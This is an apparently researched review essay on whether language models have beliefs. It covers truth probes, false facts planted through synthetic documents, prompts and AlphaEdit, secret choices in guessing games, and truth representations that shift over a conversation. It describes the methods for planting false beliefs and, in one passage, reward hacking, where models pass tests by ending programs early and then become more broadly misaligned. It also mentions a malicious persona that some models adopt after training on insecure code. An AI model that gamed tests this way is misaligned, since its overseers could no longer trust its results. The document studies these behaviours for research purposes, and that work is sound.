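The activations may still contain knowledge, since a fact can be visible in the text and also present inside the model. But success on generated answers is weak evidence for hidden knowledge unless the probe outperforms a baseline that sees only the text. Fragments are less of a concern in *Inside-Out* because its answers were short names. However, the possible preference for Wikidata's wording is a similar surface clue, and a baseline trained on the wording of the candidate answers would help test for it.

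### How much do activations add?

A probe can look impressive because it is compared with a weak baseline. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions with known answers to calculate the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers. They then used this direction to choose among answers to new questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 80.4%. But the 28.7% baseline chose answers by their length-adjusted probability and was not fitted to any examples. The method also failed to help when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, where accuracy went from 36.0% to 35.3%. The team has since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests nearly the opposite conclusion.

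*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for the confidence visible in a model's output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. The remainder depended on the model's architecture and training.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026), Li, Ma and Wang built the strongest error detector they could without using the model's activations, then measured how much activations improved it. They trained the detector on the prompt, the answer's text and format, the probabilities of its tokens and the agreement between repeated answers. One task was to recall catalogue numbers for types of cyberattack and software weakness, where inventing a number counted as an error. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding activations raised the AUC from 0.971 to 0.975 on this task and from 0.769 to 0.808 on multiple-choice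 questions.

The first gain is tiny partly because the baseline left so little room for improvement. The baseline could learn from labelled examples which catalogue numbers were real, and for Qwen2.5-7B the number alone gave an AUC of 0.983. That knowledge came from the labels, so the small gain doesn't show that the model's output already expressed everything in its activations. The multiple-choice result is more informative, but it also depended on the baseline. When Li and colleagues left the model's full response out of the baseline, the gain from activations grew from 0.039 to 0.060.

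Two studies from November 2026 also tried to predict a model's behaviour from its activations before it answered. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) examined sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than correctness. In one problem, Qwen2.5-7B correctly calculated an object's kinetic energy, but became less confident when the prompt gave a larger floor area for the laboratory. A probe of the activations predicted which problems would cause such drops with an AUC of 0.760, against 0.727 for a classifier that used only the uncertainty in the model's output, but with 135 groups of problems, the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding activations to a combination of other signals raised the AUC by 0.067, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.137.

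In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that the benefit varies greatly between models. On questions about little-known facts, activations were 24.9 percentage points better than features of the question at predicting whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer correctly. The advantage was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. A possible explanation is that Llama's developers trained it to decline questions that it tended to get confidently wrong. However, the baselines did not include the model's output probabilities, so Llama's output might already contain much of the same information as its activations.

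Kazei also pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations along the direction that best predicted correct answers. Few answers changed, and those changed about equally in both directions, with no sign that the push had brought out the right facts. Qwen had the weakest signal, so the same test on Llama would be more informative.

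## False facts planted in a model

In the experiments so far, researchers had to infer what a model knew from its answers or activations. They can avoid some of this guesswork by planting a false fact. Suppose a model used to give 350°F (about 175°C) as the temperature for baking cakes and, after training on invented documents, gives 450°F (about 230°C). The researchers know where the new answer came from, but they still have to find out whether the model believes it or only repeats it.

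Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and tested what the model did with them. They were measuring belief depth, which is how closely a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They looked for three things:

- **Generality:** the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that involve it only indirectly.
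- **Robustness:** the model keeps to the fact when it examines the fact critically or hears arguments against it.
- **Internal representation:** the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for true statements.

Generality covers much of Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion. Robustness adds a weak form of the requirement that a belief should last, which they left open.

### Three ways to plant a fact

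For each false fact, the team used a several-paragraph description of a world where it is true. In the world where cakes are baked at 450°F, for example, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The team then tried three ways of planting the facts.

The simplest method of planting a false fact was prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions a model reads before a conversation starts, and the team used the most effective one.

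The second method, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It looks for the layer that links a subject to a fact about it, then alters that layer to link the subject to a different one, such as 450°F instead of 350°F. To use it, the team had to break each description into single-sentence claims.

The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The team trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents for one fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate.

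The facts fell into four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voted in 2022 to remove abortion protections from its constitution |
| After the model's training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariffs within days |

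High scores in the last class are weak evidence that planting worked, because the original model already tended to agree with those claims. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the false claims that these events did not happen sounded more likely than the truth.

Plausibility had a large effect elsewhere too. The probability that the original model assigned to the false option in a two-way question predicted how well planting would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's own 1-to-10 ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

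### Following one fact through three tasks

To test how generally the models used the planted fact, Slocum and colleagues set tasks in which the baking temperature mattered but the models were not asked about it directly. The models had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, where hotter ovens would require different precautions, and roughly estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on oven temperature because heat affects how quickly ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the team excluded ambiguous responses.

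Prompting and document training both led the model to use planted facts in tasks like these, although less reliably for egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact without producing a coherent set of answers.

The document training results count against the rest of Broersen's argument, that knowledge in a model's weights doesn't guide behaviour unless something first puts it into words. After this training, neither the prompt nor the questions about consequences mentioned the planted fact, but it still affected the model's advice. The results don't meet a stricter test that a careful sceptic might set, in which changing one internal state changes everything that depends on it. AlphaEdit comes closest to making that kind of change, and it failed. This may be because the model doesn't store such facts in one place, or because the method works poorly on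 facts that take more than a few words to state.

It is also unclear how much the model inferred for itself. When the team generated the same number of documents, 40,000, from a wider range of instructions, the model's direct answers hardly changed, but it did much better on indirect questions. They take this as a sign that varied documents integrate a fact more deeply into the model's view of the world. But varied documents may also describe more of the fact's consequences, leaving the model less to infer. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a model without any document that mentions, say, bakery safety, and then asking it about that topic.

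The planted facts carried over to other languages. The documents were all in English, but the model gave answers that fitted the false facts just as often when the team asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

### Argument and scrutiny

A prompted model and a document-trained model can give the same false answer but respond very differently when it is challenged. In a test by Slocum and colleagues, both models wrote that Kansas voters had passed an abortion amendment that voters had actually rejected. The researchers then showed each model its own account, told it that another model had written the text, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model replied that the amendment had failed, with 59% voting against. The document-trained model disputed a minor detail of the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

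In another test, a second model argued against the planted fact for four turns. Document-trained models mostly held their position and sometimes tried to convince the second model that it was wrong, while prompted models often conceded. The prompted models evidently still had the correct information, whereas document training made that information much harder to bring out.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. The team planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. In the cake case, its reasoning mentioned the common advice to bake at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. Models switched between the false claim and the true one partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This may be because the facts were firmly planted, but it may also be because the models had not been trained to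 question their assumptions.

When a simulated web search returned a detailed true account, the models' belief in the planted facts fell substantially. Someone who sincerely believed a false report might react in the same way. The original model was about as easy to persuade of the false facts when the search returned a detailed false account. By this test, the planted facts were roughly as resistant to contrary evidence as the facts they replaced.

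The egregious facts were more fragile, and gravity is the clearest example. Newton's law and the planted version are

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^3}$$

Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under the true inverse-square law and to an eighth under the false inverse-cube law. The trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the team asked it to criticise a text that stated it. No single belief about gravity explains both responses, so the model seems to have kept the true law, added the false one, and used one or the other depending on the task. In Schwitzgebel's terms, it is somewhere between believing and not believing.

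### Was the model only pretending?

A model trained on documents that state a false fact might learn to play a character who believes it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling the original model to pretend that the fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but its performance fell when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then tested both models in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm. On subtle facts and events from before the end of the training data, the pretending model kept to the false fact much less often than the document-trained one.

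They also tried training a model to pretend, by fine-tuning it on conversations that began with an instruction to treat a false account as true. When they tested the model without the instruction, the false fact did not carry over to its ordinary answers. By contrast, when they put a warning on every training document that the contents were synthetic and false, the model still absorbed all but the egregious facts. It could easily recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but this did not stop it from absorbing their claims during training.

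These controls are good evidence against deliberate role-play, in which the model keeps a separate true answer and returns to it when the stakes are higher. They don't rule out a broader kind of performance, in which the model has learned to produce whatever a believer would write, including replies to critics.

### What the activations show

The team trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the planted facts, to check for a difference that the models' answers might not show. After document training, the probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the original as false, except for the most egregious facts. But it did much the same after prompting, even though prompted models gave up their claims under pressure. A standard truth probe therefore can't distinguish claims a model will maintain under pressure from those it will abandon.

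In a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested each probe on the one left out. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods. They failed on all the facts dated after the end of the training data and on three of the five dated before it.

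Even when the probe succeeds, the model may not disbelieve the fact. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe relied partly on features connected with how normal something is. The probe may have detected the style of the documents instead of any doubt about their contents. The planted true facts were meant to prevent this, but they can't remove every such clue.

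### One model for any false fact

Document training requires a separate run for each new set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried prompt-conditioned planting, which means training a single model to believe whatever they put in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested it with new facts.

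The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt, even in the reasoning trace. On simple questions it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably raised these rates. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

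In one example, the tag contained the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the trained model answered 28, counting to 2023. Its trace included a claim to "remember" the founding date, which was actually in the prompt. The belief rate still counts this answer as a success.

The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on tagged facts in about 90% of responses after training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, usually while openly following the tag. It acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of responses.

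Sutradhar and Roger also told the models twice that reliable sources said the opposite. The trained model still asserted the tagged fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original Qwen3-8B. Models trained on documents about a single fact resisted this pressure better.

The researchers checked for hidden doubt with the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words the model is inclined to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words at each layer were words like "false" or "mistaken". At the end of the tag, this count averaged 0.534 for the original model when the fact was false and 0.007 when it was true. For the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so it showed almost no sign of treating false facts differently from true ones.

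This could mean that the model accepts the fact, or that training taught it not to question anything in the tag. Another test gives some support to the second explanation. When well-known falsehoods appeared in the system prompt without a tag, the readout was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained ones. Inside the tag, it fell to 0.01 or less after training. If the second explanation is right, the trained models learned a general rule about text in the tag, though they may also have learned something about Apple.

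Planting false facts can also weaken a model's distinction between true and false. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a linear probe was worse at separating truth from falsehood after such training. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original Qwen gave "real" an average probability of 0.008. This rose to 0.343 after document training on a single false fact and to 0.116 after prompt-conditioned planting, although the invented things were unrelated to the planted fact.

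### When the measure becomes the target

Sutradhar and Roger tried to stop the model from citing the tag by adding a second stage of training, which rewarded responses that acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate, matched single-fact training on some tests, and increased the share of facts the model still held after two rebuttals from 47% to 55%.

But the reward was almost the same as the measure, so the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more strongly, as Sutradhar and Roger warn. Hong and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded traces for agreeing with a probe.

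One of the failed training runs shows that the belief rate can be a misleading measure of how deeply a model believes something. At a higher learning rate, the model reached the maximum belief rate of 1.0 because it wrote almost no reasoning in which it could cite the tag.

The falsity readout is a more independent check, because the researchers did not reward the model for changing it. After the second stage, facts with a higher readout were less likely to survive the rebuttals (a rank correlation of −0.37), which suggests that the readout still measured something relevant. Before that stage, the readout and survival had no clear relation.

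A milder version of the problem affects single-fact planting. Slocum and colleagues refined their method on Llama 3 70B and kept the variation that performed best. They did not train Llama on the test scores, but choosing a method by its scores also favours whatever makes a model appear to believe the planted fact. Gemma and Qwen models sometimes scored about 20% lower on tests of planted belief.

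### Does a planted belief shape later learning?

Researchers can also test a planted belief by looking for an effect that neither the training nor the usual tests target. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether a planted belief changes what a model learns next. It studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the test runs. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the hacks are acceptable largely prevents this spread, and the paper tested whether a planted belief would do the same.

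Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack a set of coding problems, it became more misaligned than models without the planted belief. On a combined score where higher is worse, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the planted belief. By contrast, an instruction in the training prompt kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to hack.

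In a second experiment, the documents said that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, this model did give more answers that judged actions this way. Jose and Stastny conclude that planting facts can create new associations that guide later learning, but does not easily override old ones, even when the model's answers suggest that it has.

Jose and Stastny's result shows that a model can pass the behavioural tests of belief depth while the planted belief lacks an effect it was expected to have. It doesn't prove that the belief was fake, since a person could sincerely think that cheating in an exercise is harmless and still pick up bad habits from it. The belief was also partly a value judgement, unlike a claim about an oven temperature, and Jose and Stastny did not probe the model's activations.

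The model also learned 350°F from documents, and training rewarded it for predicting them in the same way, so it would be premature to conclude that planted facts are performances and ordinary facts are beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether a planted belief took hold requires essentially the same methods as checking any other belief of a model, and leaves the same worries about role-play and context. Belief depth compares planted facts with ordinary ones, so a perfect score would show only that the two are alike, which would also be true if both were learned performances.

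## Whether an unspoken belief lasts through a conversation

Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on false documents mostly kept to a planted fact through four turns of argument. That fact was in the model's weights, which don't change during a conversation. Other information arises only during the conversation and never appears in its text. For example, if a user asks a chatbot to think of a number, the chatbot will say it has one, and the game that follows depends on the number staying the same.

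### Asking a model what it picked

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models play a form of Twenty Questions. The host model saw a list of ten numbers or ten named things and had to choose one secretly. The other model tried to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers asked the host, in a separate copy of the conversation, for its choice's position on the list, as a digit from 0 to 9. The host never saw its earlier answers to this question.

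The drift rate is the share of turns at which the side reply changed:

$$\text{drift rate} = \frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{number of turns}}$$

A host that replied 3, 3, 7, 7, 2 over five turns would have changed twice, a drift rate of 40%. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, so that hosts gave their most probable reply and the changes were not just random draws. The average drift rates were:

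| Host | Numbers | Named things |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 28.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54.3% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71.2% | 33.4% |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 16.77% to "over 50%", which is narrower than the range in its table. A host that picked at random from all ten items each turn would change its reply at about 90% of turns. Claude's 100% is higher, so something in the growing conversation must have made Claude give a new number each time.

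The visible answers often gave no sign of this. GPT-4o's side reply changed at 43% of turns in the number game, but a judge model found no contradictions in its yes-or-no answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning contradicted itself in 81% of number games. (The paper's formula for this measure describes games without a contradiction, but its table and discussion treat the figure as the share with one.)

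Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on 1,009 dialogues to make its choices steadier. One version penalised the model when its probabilities for the ten items moved away from their values at the first side question. The drift rate fell from 36.8% to 14.0%, but the visible answers still contained contradictions in every game. Another version trained the model to predict the side replies in the dialogues. The drift rate fell only to 31.6%, but the share of games with contradictions fell from 100% to 14%. If a single stored choice had produced both the side replies and the yes-or-no answers, we would expect them to become steadier together.

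### Was there a choice to keep?

Luo and colleagues treat the side reply as a reading of the host's internal belief, but the side question may instead prompt the host to choose on the spot. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had already argued that a chatbot playing Twenty Questions doesn't commit to an object at the start. It gives answers that fit the earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this with a "surprise version" of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the questions gradually determine the object.

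A guesser can't tell from a well-played game whether the host has chosen a number. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) simulated a game in which the host scores guesses at a five-digit number. Games lasted an average of 5.92 guesses both with honest hosts and with hosts that had no number but always answered consistently.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a model which sees only the public conversation cannot keep a secret choice. Suppose the player knows that the secret is a four-letter word ending in "zz", and guesses the letter J. The right reply is yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the model draws its reply $y_t$ from probabilities $\pi$ that depend only on the conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the new guess, $x_t$:

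$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Those probabilities are the same whichever word the model silently chose, so the choice can't affect the reply. Kocakir and Ugurdag make the same point about hardware. A server may store the activations for earlier words to avoid recomputing them, but the words and the weights completely determine those activations. The only random step is when the program draws a token, so the server keeps no record of a random choice that the model never writes down.

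However, the proof assumes that the model might have chosen either word. A model that always chose "jazz" in response to a particular prompt could base every later reply on that choice without writing it down. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar over a shorter span of text when it planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". So a model can hold an unspoken choice if the text determines what that choice is.

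This makes the drift more informative, because the hosts could have kept to one item and didn't. But we still can't tell whether they settled on an item and later abandoned it, or never settled on one. A steady side reply would be ambiguous too. Once the answers have ruled out all but one item, a consistent host has to name that item, whether or not it chose it at the start. Researchers could learn more by training a probe on a host's activations at the end of the instructions. If the probe predicted the item the host later named, and changing those activations changed the yes-or-no answers to match, that would be good evidence that the host had stored a choice.

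### Choices written where the model can read them

Models that reason before answering can write their choice in a reasoning trace, but then the result depends on whether the software keeps the trace. Some interfaces delete it after each turn, according to Kocakir and Ugurdag, while some newer ones keep it. Luo and colleagues do not say whether earlier traces stayed in the context. They suggest that reasoning models drifted more in the number game because they overthought a simple task. But these models may have chosen a number, and the software may have deleted the only record of it.

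Baldelli and colleagues compared the two arrangements directly. They played four turns of Hangman with each of four open-weight models, then split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed in the first branch. Models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the researchers deleted the traces, and in 82% to 98% when they kept them. The two largest models did better with a short private note that they rewrote each turn, passing in 98% and 100% of games.

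So models are fairly good at keeping a choice they have written down, but in an ordinary chat they usually have no lasting choice to keep. A chatbot that claims to have thought of a number is therefore clearly mimicking what a person who had thought of one would say, since usually nothing in the system corresponds to the number.

Keeping the traces was less effective when the model played a patient with a secret illness. Pass rates ranged from 16% to 82%, although the lowest-scoring model, Qwen3 32B, often named the illness during the conversation, which counted as a failure.

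Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a way to test for a choice without asking the model to name it. They told models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. An honest host with a number in mind would say yes to that number and no to the rest, so its chances of saying yes must add up to 1:

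$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, which means they almost always denied having chosen whichever number they were asked about. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, but apparently by accident, since its total was 2.18 when it had three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when it had twenty. The models that did say yes mostly said it to 7, which people also tend to pick.

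Contradictions are weaker evidence than these totals, because a host can also contradict itself by answering a question wrongly. In a longer game about the size, weight and other properties of everyday objects, GPT-4o answered 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When Huang and colleagues told it the object at every question, that rose only to 21%. When they also gave it the correct ranking of the objects, it rose to 27.5%. They conclude that the main obstacle is keeping the object in mind, but GPT-4o still contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of games when it was given both the object and the ranking.

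The same caution applies to five games that Kocakir and Ugurdag played against ChatGPT's voice mode. In each game, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number and contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one, its answers left only one possible number, which it then rejected. Poor scoring could explain some of this. But at the end of four games it named a number that conflicted with at least four of its own answers, and at the end of the other it said it had forgotten its number.

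### When true and false answers change places

The model's treatment of a topic can also change when the topic is explicitly present in the conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the direction in activations that separates true answers from false ones, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each one with both possible answers, and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe to find this direction using general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

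To summarise how well the probe did on a set of questions, they used a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the false one. The formula compares the probe's scores, whereas a logit margin compares the model's logits. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −3, the question adds 5 to the total. If the scores are swapped, it adds −5. A negative total means that the probe has true and false the wrong way round.

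The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The margin became negative, even for questions about basic science. The probe may have learned to detect the answer that fit the context, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, the researchers trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day conversations together, so that it had to find a direction that separated true from false in both.

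They used the new probe in two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Other models had supplied the chatbot's lines in both, and the researchers replayed the scripts to Gemma as if it had written them itself. By the end, the margin for questions about the topic was negative, while the margin for general facts was much the same as before. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage it got right:

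| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The chakras result is clearer than the consciousness result, because the consciousness questions treat the claim that the model has experiences as false, which some people would dispute. The margin changed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live, keeping the user's side as close as possible to the script, so the replay did not cause the effect.

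The probe still worked for general facts in the same conversations, so a general failure in long conversations can't be the whole explanation. The direction may instead track what the current speaker takes to be true. The opposite-day control doesn't exclude this, because a person playing that game knows the answers are false, whereas the chatbot in the chakras script seems to mean what it says.

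Several of the results fit this second explanation. When Gemma read a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. A clearly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat, though much less than the conversations did. When the researchers added a final exchange to the chakras script in which the chatbot criticised its earlier claims, the margin for chakras questions moved part of the way back, but the margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank.

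The researchers recorded these activations after the answer was already in place, so the results don't show that the direction drives what Gemma says. In a separate test, they changed activations just before the answer along a direction that normally made "yes" more likely. This change made "yes" less likely after the chakras conversation, but worked much as usual after the consciousness conversation. They tested only a few conversations. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

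### Role play without an actor

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role play rather than changes of belief. Shanahan is one of them, so this is not an independent endorsement of his account, but the account does explain the results of both experiments. It holds that a chatbot continues the conversation as some suitable character would. The chatbot can therefore play a host who has picked a number without picking one, or a believer in chakras when the conversation already contains statements by a believer.

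Shanahan and colleagues think that a language model, unlike an actor with views of their own, has no true voice behind its characters. They call it "role-play all the way down". On this view, the helpful assistant that denies the power of chakras at the start of a chat is also a character, and Gemma switched roles during the conversation rather than departing from a real opinion. Its answers about general facts would stay the same because nearly every character agrees, for example, that sound can't travel through a vacuum.

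Shanahan's role-play account has trouble explaining a result from Slocum and colleagues. A model they trained on false documents kept to subtle falsehoods more firmly than a model told to pretend. Shanahan could reply that the training changed what the assistant character believes. That may be right, but then some characters' beliefs are much harder to dislodge than others', and calling it role play doesn't explain why.

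### Whose belief changed?

Whether a belief lasted depends partly on what is supposed to have held it. If it was the trained network, its beliefs did not change, because its weights are the same before and after the chakras conversation and a new chat starts with the usual answers. But the same network also produces conversations that express incompatible opinions, and it is hard to find one set of beliefs that fits them all. The hardware is no better a candidate, since one conversation can run on several servers and one chip can serve many conversations.

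Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation thread. He uses the prefix to leave open whether they are genuine beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggested that each conversation might create a separate agent. On this view, the entity tied to the conversation did change its mind about chakras.

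Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, accept much of this but disagree with Chalmers's view that the same entity continues when a company switches models partway through a conversation. They point out that the new model has to reread the text and compute its own activations, so any unwritten plan may be lost. If the switch came after Haiku had written "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". They therefore count a new mind for each model.

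Jonathan Birch thinks that no lasting entity exists, because little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) call this view illusionism, since it treats the character as something the user projects onto the text. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step also draws on stored activations from earlier ones, and they support this with a small experiment. They took a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored activations at the model's own earlier words towards those of an ordinary assistant. Then they asked ten times who it was. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model".

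This is preliminary causal evidence that an unwritten internal state from earlier in a conversation can affect what a model says later. The model still can't use that state to store a randomly chosen secret, because in normal use the text determines the activations that make up the state.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider whether beliefs belong to personas, stable characters that recur across conversations. Examples are the helpful assistant and the malicious character that some models adopt after training on insecure code. A persona could count as a separate mind in each conversation or as a single mind across all of them. Under either view, the assistant never came to believe in chakras, because a different persona was speaking by then.

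If every change of belief counts as a change of believer, stability becomes trivial, because no belief can fail to last. Beckmann and Butlin respond by identifying personas, independently of any particular opinion, by the regions of activations in which a model tends to settle. They admit that the evidence for such regions is partial.

The scripted argument is also hard to reconcile with their account. They distinguish personas from shallower roles, and cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which convincing historical roles left a model's representation of truth largely intact. Two debaters who alternate with every message look more like roles than personas, yet in Gemma the representation changed with each speaker. Perhaps it changed because the debaters were arguing about what they themselves were.

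### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A change of opinion during a conversation doesn't show that a model had no belief to begin with, because people adapt to context too. A lawyer argues for whichever client they represent, and a guest may leave a dinner persuaded of something they had thought absurd. Even a drastic change needn't produce a new person. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed completely after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most people think the same man survived the accident.

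Someone who silently picks 62 in a guessing game can usually remember it until the game ends, and would give the same number if a friend asked them privately after every question. They might forget it or cheat, but they did choose a number at the start. A language model can keep the same number only if the text of the conversation determines its choice or if it has somewhere private to write the number down.

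The lawyer also keeps her own opinion and can state it outside the courtroom. Nobody has shown that Gemma keeps a second, unchanged representation of the truth about chakras while it plays the believer. One might exist, since the probe reads only one direction in the activations.

In the replayed conversations, Gemma's activations changed after it read a script that another model had written but that was presented as Gemma's own words. This situation has no everyday human counterpart, because a person shown a transcript of claims she had never made would normally remember not making them, while Gemma had no record of the conversation apart from the script.

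## Whether one underlying belief predicts many answers

If a model believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, that belief should affect the probability it states, whether it recommends a test, and which bets on the diagnosis it would accept, even when each question comes in a separate prompt. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, predicts its other answers about the same case.

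### Sixteen questions about each case

The study used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model judged whether a real patient had chronic kidney disease, given details such as age and blood pressure history. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about two versions of a social science survey and predicted which would produce the higher average response.

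For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. Three of them asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve attached a rule to the decision, and the researchers worded each rule in three ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
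- Assume that missing a case is twice as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- Take or refuse a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Saying yes to all three gives the best average result when the probability is above one third. If the gain or cost in the rule is $r$ instead of 2, the switching point is a probability of $1/(r+1)$. The researchers used four values of $r$, which put the switching point at 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

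### One number and a simple rule

Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1. The chance that the model says yes to a decision depends on $z$ as follows:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{logit}(z)$$

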